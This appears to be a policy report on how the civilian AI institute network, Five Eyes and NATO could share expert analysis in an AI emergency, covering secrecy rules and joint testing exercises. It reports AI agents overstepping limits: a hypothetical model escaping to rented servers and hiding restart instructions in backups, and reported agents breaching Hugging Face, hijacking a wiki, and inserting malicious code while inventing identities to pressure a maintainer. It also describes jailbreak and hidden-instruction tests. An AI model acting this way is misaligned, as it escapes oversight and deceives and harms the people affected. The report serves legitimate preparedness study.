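# Five Eyes and NATO as channels for allied expert analysis in an AI emergency

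## Allied emergency analysis of AI and the three channels for it

An AI emergency is a sudden event or discovery involving an AI system that threatens serious harm across borders and that governments must assess in hours or days. Emergency analysis is the technical part of that assessment, which means working out what the system did or can do, how serious the emergency is, and what would contain it. Allied governments have three existing channels for doing this work together: a civilian network of government AI institutes, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and the NATO military alliance. Five Eyes and NATO already have secure communications and rules for sharing secrets, but they include a different set of countries from the civilian network and exist for other purposes.

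*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. The scenario raises the questions of who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. To extend the example across borders, suppose the developer is in California, the rented computers are in Japan and the Netherlands, and the first visible harm is a series of break-ins to British hospitals' computer systems. The US government can go to the developer, whose staff know the model best. Japanese and Dutch authorities can order local cloud firms to preserve records or shut machines down. British investigators have the traces of the attacks. None of these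 governments could tell on its own whether the break-ins and the escaped model are part of the same event.

Parts of this have already happened. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company did not know whose model was behind it until OpenAI came forward the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI, an American developer, also had to report to the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

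Not knowing the source matters because the right response depends on it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times with different players, who took the parts of senior US national security officials. The players first faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. They preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put fast attribution near the top of their needs. Because all the roles were American, the exercise is much stronger evidence of what one government would want to know than of how allies would find it out together.

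### What counts as an emergency, and what the analysts do

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) defined AI emergency preparedness as a government's capacity to detect and prepare for AI-related dangers to national security that leave little time to act. This definition does not cover when an incident in one country becomes other countries' business. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding that. Some concern the kind of harm, its severity, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Others concern whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems have too. One criterion, which the escaped model in the example would meet on the day it escaped, calls for immediate escalation before any harm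 has occurred. It applies when a model has given help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone or something has taken a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of the developer's control, or when the developer has lost control of the model.

Gomez and colleagues argue that early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The third condition is also the best reason for allied analysis. Current law, by contrast, mostly requires reporting only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the removal of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and most of the EU AI Act's categories of serious incident also require harm to have occurred.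 A developer could therefore know of an escape for some time before being legally required to report it.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and found that five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. One of those three involved military AI targeting, which the framework excludes because it follows existing regulations in exempting military systems. This is a reason to have a channel that can handle military cases. The framework is also poorly suited to slow harms spread over large populations, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Those harms may be serious, but they are not emergencies in the sense used here because they don't require decisions within days.

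Emergency analysis has five steps:

1. **Reach the model and the evidence.** The analysts need the model itself or a close copy, the developer's records of what it did, and logs from the networks it touched. These usually sit with different companies.
2. **Reproduce the finding.** A second team checks that the model really can do what the first team reported. This carries its own danger. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, describes how AI agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it.
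3. **Judge severity.** How far could the harm spread, how fast, and would the obvious countermeasures work?
4. **Agree a joint view**, including a plain statement of what the teams still disagree about.
5. **Warn those who must act**, who may be cloud firms, hospitals, or governments that had no part in the analysis.

Little of this would go well if governments improvised it. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios and judged that all but one generally needed advance preparation. In scenarios where developers lose control of an AI system, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute. These are the research team's own ratings, at most two per capability, and the team treats them as tentative, but experience in older fields supports the general point. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that nuclear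 safety, pandemic and cybersecurity regimes all provide a prior commitment to notify others, compatible procedures and a standing place to meet in a crisis.

### The three channels

The civilian channel is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institute network). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes its purpose as building shared scientific understanding and recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The American member is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some early supporters hoped the network would do more. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the Organisation for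 Economic Co-operation and Development's AI policy site, OECD.AI, suggested that it could become a rapid international response mechanism, with protocols for sharing data and for emergency communication. The article named sensitive data as one of the obstacles. The network has since concentrated on testing methods and published guidance.

Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War, which the two governments made permanent in 1946. Its original work was signals intelligence, which means intercepting and deciphering other countries' communications. Its members are used to sharing raw material and half-formed judgements that none of them would publish, which is useful in an emergency. However, their agencies developed to watch foreign states,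 which are a different kind of subject from a model built by an American company.

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, was founded in 1949 for collective defence, and its members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. They decide by consensus and share security rules, classified networks and a permanent headquarters where their officials meet every day. NATO can bring many governments to a shared position, including many that have neither a frontier AI developer nor a large intelligence service, but it was not designed to do technical research.

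### The vocabulary of secrecy

The advantage of the two older channels is mostly their rules for handling secrets. A clearance is a government's formal finding, after vetting, that a person may see secrets up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Vetting for the higher levels often takes months, so starting it when the emergency begins is usually too late, although some governments can grant temporary access. A cleared person must also have a need to know, which means that their work requires the particular information. For example, a submarine expert's clearance does not entitle them to read about an escaped AI model.

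Under clearance reciprocity, one government accepts another's security clearances, so people who hold them need not be vetted again. A security-of-information agreement is a treaty or pact in which governments promise to protect each other's secrets to matching standards. The agreement allows officials to share a classified report without first negotiating how the other side will store it, but does not require them to share anything.

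Originator control works in the opposite direction by letting whoever supplied a secret decide who else may see it. Suppose British analysts conclude, partly from an American intelligence report, that the hospital break-ins came from the escaped model. They cannot share that conclusion with Japan until the United States agrees, even if the machines to switch off are in Japan. One way round this is a tear line, the point in a classified report below which the text is written for people with less clearance or none. Japanese officials might then learn which machines to isolate without learning how the intelligence was obtained.

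All these rules govern state secrets, but a model's weights and a developer's logs are ordinarily company property, protected by trade-secret law and contracts. A Top Secret clearance gives nobody a right to inspect them, and involving Five Eyes or NATO does not by itself provide access.

The civilian institutes could in principle use the same rules. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that developers should tell the institutes about early signs of dangerous capabilities, and that the institutes should classify this information if necessary and share it with one another through existing arrangements for classified exchange. This can work only where the governments have such an arrangement and the staff on both ends hold clearances. Mengesha and colleagues note that allies can trade crisis scenarios freely when these contain no intelligence, so planning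 together is easier than sharing live evidence.

### Who belongs to which channel

The institute network has ten members: nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten members as the UK government did in December 2025. Germany was not on the July list but may join next. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, which the government intends to bring into the network, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). India has an institute but is not on the list either. Five Eyes still has its five members, and NATO has had 32 since Sweden joined in March 2024.

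| Countries | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| 22 other EU states, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland | Only through the EU | No | Yes |
| Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye | No | No | Yes |
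| Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta | Only through the EU | No | No |

All the Five Eyes states except New Zealand are therefore in the institute network. Moving emergency analysis from the network to Five Eyes would exclude France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Moving it to NATO would keep France and add 28 countries that have no seat of their own in the network, though the EU already represents 22 of them there. It would exclude Australia, all four members in Asia and Africa, and the EU as a body, including the European Commission, which receives developers' incident reports under the AI Act.

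Only Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to all three channels. In the example of the escaped model, Five Eyes would include the developer's government and the victims' government, but neither country where the model is running. NATO would add the Netherlands. The institute network would add Japan but include the Netherlands only through the EU. It is also the channel least suited to sharing the secret evidence.

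### Five questions for any channel

A channel's usefulness depends only in fairly small part on who its members are. Five questions are a better guide to it, and cases from the British and American nuclear partnership of 1958 to the AI events of 2026 offer evidence on them.

1. **Can the analysts reach the model and the evidence?** Wählisch points out that the institutes' access depends on companies choosing to cooperate. On the Hugging Face breach, cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European policy think tank, observes that everything the public knows rests on two companies' willingness to disclose it. The players in RAND's exercise ran into the same problem from the government side, since they would have needed information from the owners of the affected networks.

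2. **Can they share findings lawfully within hours?** A channel may have excellent secure lines and still lose two days to an originator's consent. A civilian channel may have no such rule and also no agreed procedure. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from another think tank, advised members to identify what kinds of information they should share and to develop mechanisms for doing so.

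3. **Do enough of the right experts hold clearances?** Many of RAND's players noted that AI talent is concentrated in private firms. If the six people who best understand a model work for its developer and none has a clearance, a classified channel may connect everyone except them.

4. **Are their judgements independent of one another?** Five governments that all rely on one developer's account, or on one ally's intelligence report, have something closer to one opinion than to five. Dependence can also come from wanting to stay on good terms. Wählisch notes that an institute which criticises a company too forcefully may put its future access at risk. National interests enter as well: NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for sound measurement science.

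5. **Will governments and companies outside the group act on the conclusion?** An institute can find a dangerous capability and, as Wählisch says of the British one, still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. A secret finding has a further handicap, because the people who must act on it may see only the instruction and none of the evidence. A Japanese cloud firm that gets a warning from a club to which Japan does not belong, asking it to disconnect a paying customer tonight, has to decide how far to trust it.

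## The civilian institutes' joint tests, 2024 to 2026

The institute network has run three joint testing exercises, the first shortly before its formal launch, and has published one guide to testing. Its founding members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with the United States as first chair, according to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations and the network a forum. They planned to research the risks of advanced AI, build common testing practices, work towards shared ways of interpreting test results, and include countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies all four plans, including any sharing of results from members' domestic tests, with "as appropriate"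 or "where appropriate".

This looseness went back to the statement governments had signed in Seoul six months earlier. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Seoul text set no specific goals or mechanisms, and urges members to add priorities, deliverables and timelines. IAPS described the network at that point as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for making decisions. The money announced at the launch, more than $11 million according to NIST's fact sheet, was for research on AI-generated content.

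### Three exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had tried testing together before the launch. In October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They met weekly, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 checks whether a model invents answers that a text does not contain, and MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The teams knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to learn how several governments could run the same test together.

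On the maths problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three prompted the model in much the same way. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to small differences in how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On SQuAD 2.0, the US team got a score of 82.7 and the British team 73.3. This gap wasn't caused by an error. The US team had spent longer refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step.

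If careful teams with an easy test and several weeks can differ by six points because of a software setting, two governments examining an escaped model overnight may well disagree about whether it can do something dangerous. They would then need to find out whether the disagreement is real or comes from how they ran the tests. The teams in the pilot did this by sharing raw logs and code, which was harmless because the model was public and the questions were school maths. If the model is unreleased and the test concerns cyberattacks or pathogens, a government or developer would be very reluctant to send those logs to nine other members.

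Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested models in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) came out on 10 February 2025, less than twelve weeks after the pilot's results. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. About 700 prompts per language covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

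Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Each result comes from a single run and, for most languages, a small number of human reviewers, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one result.

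The largest exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The network published the results alongside its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two strands in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could make a mistake because the request was vague, for example when two recipients had the same name.

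The larger model passed about 46% of these tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, whereas the best pass rates in the language exercise had reached about 99%. The low pass rates reflect both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, because an agent also failed if it could not work the tools needed for a harmless task. Such failures ran at about 30% on harmless tasks in English. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. An institute therefore could not have left the grading to software, which is a problem when people are scarce.

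Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models through hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode, under varied settings. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), yielded almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what they could do. The two published accounts also contradict each other. In the full report, Model E got worse as testers made its output more random and Model F did not, while UK AISI's shorter version reports the reverse. Such an error does no harm in a methods paper, but in an emergency analysis it would lead a minister who read only the summary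 to worry about the wrong model.

None of the accounts gives the agent exercise's exact length, though UK AISI lists time constraints among the exercise's limitations. The results came out five months after those of the language exercise. The United States is not among the participants in either exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. In January 2026 Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller joint test of whether agents leak data in everyday tasks, which they reported in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The network's announcements of February and July 2026 mention no fourth exercise.

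### From safety to measurement

By the time CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, the network was moving away from any operational role. The members dropped "safety" from its name, and the UK government announced that they would focus even more on the science of measurement. The American reasons for staying were partly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

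As coordinator, the UK took on turning the members' shared lessons into guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out what members agreed on in San Diego. Some of the agreed practices would help in an emergency. Evaluators should state their uncertainty, let others repeat their work, and write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. The members left open what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

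The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is a competent manual for automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It advises evaluators to try out their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, provider and settings, which a second team needs to reproduce a finding. They should also check whether a model has cheated or changed its behaviour because it recognised a test.

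The manual's scope is narrow, however. It leaves out tests of agents, adversarial testing of safeguards, assessments that need domain experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. Analysts dealing with the escaped model described earlier would need most of these within the first day. The network chose automated tests because new outside evaluators are likely to start with them, and UK AISI writes that members will turn to agents next. In a companion piece that comes close to emergency practice, France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to start with the decision their work must inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to test in more depth.

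### What an emergency would require

An emergency channel needs at least a duty to notify, a common secure system, a shared rule on clearances and staff on call. The mission statement, the exercise reports, the 2025 announcement and the 2026 guidance provide for none of these. Members may have private arrangements, especially bilateral ones, but a government relying on the published documents could not assume that anyone would alert it in an emergency.

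Before the launch, IAPS suggested that the network provide secure protocols for sharing technical details about AI systems. Its model was the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which it said played a similar role among financial intelligence units. IAPS also thought that methods for testing national-security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Among the network's members, the clearest examples are Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

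By 2026, the secure sharing of sensitive test results was still hypothetical. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for openness by default but would keep jailbreak methods and dangerous test questions from the public. It writes that jailbreak results "could be securely transmitted" to trustworthy bodies such as the network's members, but names no system for doing so.

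A single institute can move much faster than the network's exercises did. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed odd data transfers during a cyber test and so discovered the unauthorised actions by agents that Wählisch describes. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, and found that agents had acted this way in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published an account a week later. But the agents and the systems they ran on were its own, so it needed no other government's permission to look at the logs or stop the test. In the agent exercise a year earlier, the fraud and leakage strand had used only simulated tools, partly to avoid such effects.

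### Where the expertise lies

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put its technical team at more than 30 researchers shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024. That figure predates the network, and comparable current figures for members' staff and budgets are lacking. The joint exercises are a better guide to what each member can do. The language report lists 46 contributors and the agent report 70, but much of their work was translation and checking answers. Singapore ran the main tests in both the language exercise and the fraud and leakage strand. Only the UK, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Counting CAISI, four members have a public record of this kind of testing, though others may have the skill and not have used it in the exercises.

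The United States also has the clearest route to testing classified questions at home. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, which tests models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its founding members include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (the American signals intelligence service) and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies. The announcement does not mention classified tests, but these agencies hold the relevant secrets and have the cleared staff. The network's documents describe no equivalent in other member countries. A Japanese or Kenyan analyst who needed to know whether a model's weapon design would work might therefore depend on an American answer that they could not check.

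### Thurnherr's three tiers

Most of what the network could learn in an emergency would have to come from the American and British institutes, which have the closest access to frontier developers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two to decide what to pass on. Information is worth considering if sharing it would build consensus, trust or capacity among the members. The institutes would then sort it into three tiers by asking whether it contains companies' proprietary information, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

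| Tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts; test results, once the model is on the market |
| "High Trust": withhold from the network, perhaps share with particular allies | Test results from before a model's release, if the release has not yet happened; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

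Unreleased models fall into the withheld tier mainly because the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. A developer that lends a model for testing does not want its rivals to learn what the model can do. If an institute shares results with ten governments and one of them leaks, the developer may stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers could not force it to resume. Thurnherr adds that rival states could use the information to erode the American or British lead. A malicious reader might also learn from test results which dangerous abilities are worth pursuing.

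Around the time of the network's launch, the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and gave their findings to OpenAI, according to NIST.

The scheme works badly in an emergency if applied as written. Suppose again that an unreleased model has escaped from a Californian developer and is running in Japan and the Netherlands. Everything the American and British institutes know about the model is pre-release information, the escape is a cyber incident at an AI company, and examining the model requires access to an unreleased system. All of this belongs to the tier withheld from the network. Japan would have an agreed definition of an AI incident and some good testing software, but no information about the model running in its data centres.

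Thurnherr did not write the framework for emergencies, but it leaves some room for sharing in one. The top tier allows sharing with trusted allies, less detailed reports of cyber incidents might go to the whole network, and the framework will need frequent revision. Its test, which weighs benefits against risks, also points towards more sharing once harm has begun, because the benefit of telling Japan is far larger when Japan can switch the machines off. To do that, Japan needs to know how to recognise the model's traffic, what the model is likely to do next and whether shutting it down could make things worse, but it does not need the model's weights. The institutes could work out in advance which of these details they would release. Otherwise, deciding "case by case" will mean consulting lawyers and the developer during the emergency.

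The scheme is much less of an obstacle if the dangerous model is already public. If someone discovers that a downloadable model can guide an attack on water systems, for example, there is no unreleased access to protect and the weights are already public, so only the test methods and the details of the attack remain sensitive. The network has rehearsed a similar situation, since its exercises mostly used open models.

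### The case for the network

The strongest argument for using the network anyway is its membership, because the computers or victims in an emergency may be in Japan, Kenya, Singapore or South Korea, which belong to neither Five Eyes nor NATO. IAPS argued in 2024 that no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks, and that wider participation would bring money and legitimacy and help identify problems that a narrow group might miss. The language exercise gives this argument some support, since a model might refuse an attacker's request in English but comply in Telugu, and a testing team without a Telugu speaker might not notice.

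Openness also has technical value. The network's testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are public, as are the language exercise's test questions, so a cloud firm or a government outside the network can rerun a test instead of trusting the result. Independent repetition also catches mistakes, as it did in the pilot when Singapore's maths score turned out to be six points too low. Thurnherr warns that institutes which share everything and avoid all duplication could end up with a research "monoculture". Having ten teams with their own staff offers some protection against that, provided they can get the evidence.

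The leading institutes also have good relations with the companies. CSIS recounts that in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that asked Congress to give the American institute a basis in law. CAISI has since become the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI and has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. A developer with a frightening test result therefore already has a civilian office to call. But these relationships belong to individual institutes, so the other members benefit only as far as CAISI and UK AISI can share what they learn without losing the companies' trust.

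## Five Eyes: shared secrets and the turn to frontier AI in 2026

Five Eyes works on the presumption, agreed by its founders, that members share everything within a defined field unless one of them has a reason not to. Thurnherr would apply the opposite presumption to unreleased models. The founders also set up communication lines, liaison posts and security rules for this sharing. These arrangements would be hard to use in an AI emergency because much of the evidence about a frontier model lies outside the agreed field, and many of the people who could interpret it have no clearance.

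### What the partners share by default

British and American officials signed the founding agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. Each side promised to give the other all the communications intelligence its agencies produced, "without request and as a matter of routine", according to AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The NSA says the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

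The current agreement is still secret. Privacy International sued for it and obtained appendices dating from no later than 1961 (*Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*, 2018). The fullest public text is in the NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file of revisions that includes wording American and British officials informally agreed on in October 1956. This text is a good guide to how the partnership was designed but, after seventy years, a weaker guide to what its members do today.

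The 1956 text has different rules for findings and methods. Findings include intercepted traffic, decrypted and translated messages, and analysis of who communicates with whom. One party could keep a finding out of the exchange only if the other agreed. It could withhold a method without agreement, but it had to notify the other party and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. Under the same rules, GCHQ, the British signals agency, would learn what a dangerous AI model had done. If the Americans would not reveal how they had got the model to do it, GCHQ would still know that such a method existed. The institute network has no published duty of this kind.

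The duty to share covers only intelligence from foreign communications, and the 1956 text's definition of a foreign country leaves out the United States and the whole Commonwealth. If the NSA overheard a hostile state's officers discussing a stolen model, British analysts would get the material automatically. But if the NSA tested the same model on a copy lent by its Californian developer, nothing in the text would oblige the agency to share the results. The present agreement may be broader, but under the published wording the partners do not automatically share test results and developers' logs, which emergency analysts would want first.

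Another clause limits what analysts can tell companies. Neither party may pass information from intercepted communications to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless it notifies the other party and gets its consent each time. Warning a hospital would be unlikely to breach this clause, but telling an AI developer how a rival's model escaped might.

The rules for third parties are stricter. Under the 1956 text, each party needs the other's agreement before it deals with a third party on communications intelligence. A separate British-American agreement of 1961, which Privacy International also obtained, covers all classified information. The receiving government may not release it to a third government without approval, may use it only for the stated purpose, and must respect any trade secrets in it. Japan and the Netherlands, where the escaped model is running in the example, are both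 third parties. Governments have sometimes treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a British parliamentary committee might be unable to see the American intelligence behind a decision to shut down a British data centre.

The five were not equal partners under the 1956 arrangements. Australia, Canada and New Zealand did not count as third parties, but London and Washington each promised not to give them the other's material without consent. The United States could make arrangements with Australia and New Zealand only through London or with London's approval. Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly staffed a signals centre in Melbourne, which exchanged all material on shared tasks with the NSA, though in special circumstances either could withhold material "at its discretion". The published terms do not require either to tell the other when it does so. Australia now has its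 own signals agency and deals with Washington directly, but nobody outside government can say whether it has gained Britain's right to be told when material is withheld.

UKUSA's practical arrangements would help most in an emergency. The 1956 text provides for dedicated telecommunications links between the agencies and a senior liaison officer in each capital. Liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced communications intelligence. The directors could also lend each other specialists, and the text encourages short visits to deal with special problems. So when something goes wrong, a British official is probably already in the right American building and knows whom to ask. These arrangements depend on continued goodwill, because either party may end the agreement at any time by giving notice, and the United States has suspended intelligence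 sharing with partners before.

### One finding's route to Canberra

Suppose the NSA examines a copy of the escaped model and finds that the model hides instructions for restarting itself in cloud firms' backup files. An analyst at Australia's AI institute in Canberra has noticed odd backup traffic and needs this finding today. A security-of-information treaty that the United States and Australia signed in 2002 covers all departments of both governments, so it applies to the civilian institute as well as to the Australian Signals Directorate. Sharing the finding still requires several permissions.

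1. **The developer's terms.** If the developer lent the model under a contract that limits who may see the results, the NSA needs the developer's consent or a legal power to override it. Intelligence agreements supply neither.
2. **The originator's marking.** The NSA team that writes the report chooses a release marking, under rules in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. "REL TO USA, AUS" clears the report for Australia. "RELIDO" leaves the choice to a designated disclosure official. "DISPLAY ONLY" would let the Australians look at the report without keeping a copy, which is awkward for someone who has to search logs with it.
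3. **The disclosure test.** Whoever decides on release must find that it fits American policy, brings the United States an identifiable benefit and leaves the secret adequately protected, according to ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. A close ally in an emergency should pass easily. The harder condition concerns unpublished intelligence on a "U.S. person", a term that includes American companies. Officials may release it only where the rules on collecting and sharing such information allow, so the report may have to describe the model without naming its developer.
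4. **Transmission at a matching level.** The report travels through government channels, and Australia must protect it at least as strictly as its own secrets of the corresponding level.
5. **The analyst's clearance and duties.** Australia must be able to assure the Americans that the analyst holds the right clearance and needs the finding for official work. If the report is Top Secret and the analyst is cleared only to Secret, someone else has to read it.
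6. **Any onward warning.** Before telling a Japanese cloud firm what to look for, Australia needs written American consent.

A committee of the Australian Parliament examined the treaty in 2002 and asked what happens when the two countries' classification levels do not match. Australia then had four, from Restricted to Top Secret, and defence officials said the Americans would treat Australian Restricted material as their own Confidential. The officials conceded that deciding how much harm a leak would do is always somewhat subjective. These are small problems, and the governments dealt with them long ago. If the developer does not object and the NSA writes its report for Australia from the start, the rest of the route to the analyst could take minutes, which no institute outside the partnership could count on.

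A NOFORN marking at the second step would stop the finding there. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars disclosure in any form to any foreign government, including Five Eyes members, without the originating agency's consent. A document as a whole takes the most protective marking of any of its parts. One NOFORN sentence on how the NSA obtained the model's logs would therefore hold back the entire report until someone separated that sentence from the rest, and in the meantime the analyst in Canberra might not know that the report exists.

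Some Australians work inside the NSA as "integrees". *What's the Policy on Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?*, a leaked internal note from 2006 that The Intercept published in 2018, explains that even integrees need the originator's approval for each NOFORN item, and that their supervisors must record every release. It calls the hardship of keeping these records "intentional so that release is not done lightly". An Australian could therefore sit a few desks from the team that made the discovery and be unable to read about it. The NSA may have relaxed its practice since 2006, but the ODNI rules still require the originator's consent. A report may also have several originators. If it combines an NSA intercept, an FBI log and a national laboratory's test, each marked NOFORN by its supplier, all three suppliers must agree to the release.

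American policy leans towards release. ODNI's *ICD 403* directs agencies to keep restrictive markings to a minimum and to write reports at a level suitable for foreign partners. Intelligence created since June 2010 without any marking counts as RELIDO, so release is not blocked if an author forgets to add one. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* sets out a separate procedure for urgent cases, which agency heads can decide. With senior officials pressing for release, a NOFORN marking would probably delay a finding by hours rather than weeks. But somebody in Washington first has to realise that Canberra needs the finding, and the people most likely to realise it are AI specialists who may never see the report either.

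The ODNI rules apply only to intelligence. If CAISI had discovered the same thing in its own testing, its agreement with the developer would have governed what Canberra could learn.

### Where the partnership would find AI experts

The signals agencies employ people who break codes, get into foreign networks and analyse intercepted data. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK each keep their national cyber security centre inside the signals agency. The United States divides the work between the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. These centres are well suited to tracing the hospital break-ins, recognising the attacker's tools and telling other hospitals what to block. The agencies publish little about their AI staff, so it is harder to judge whether they could work out why a model behaved as it did,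 or what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) announced in June 2026, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, that it was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with providers to understand the cyber risks. It did not name the models. Its access suggests that Five Eyes would bring in a team with some hands-on experience that the institute network lacks.

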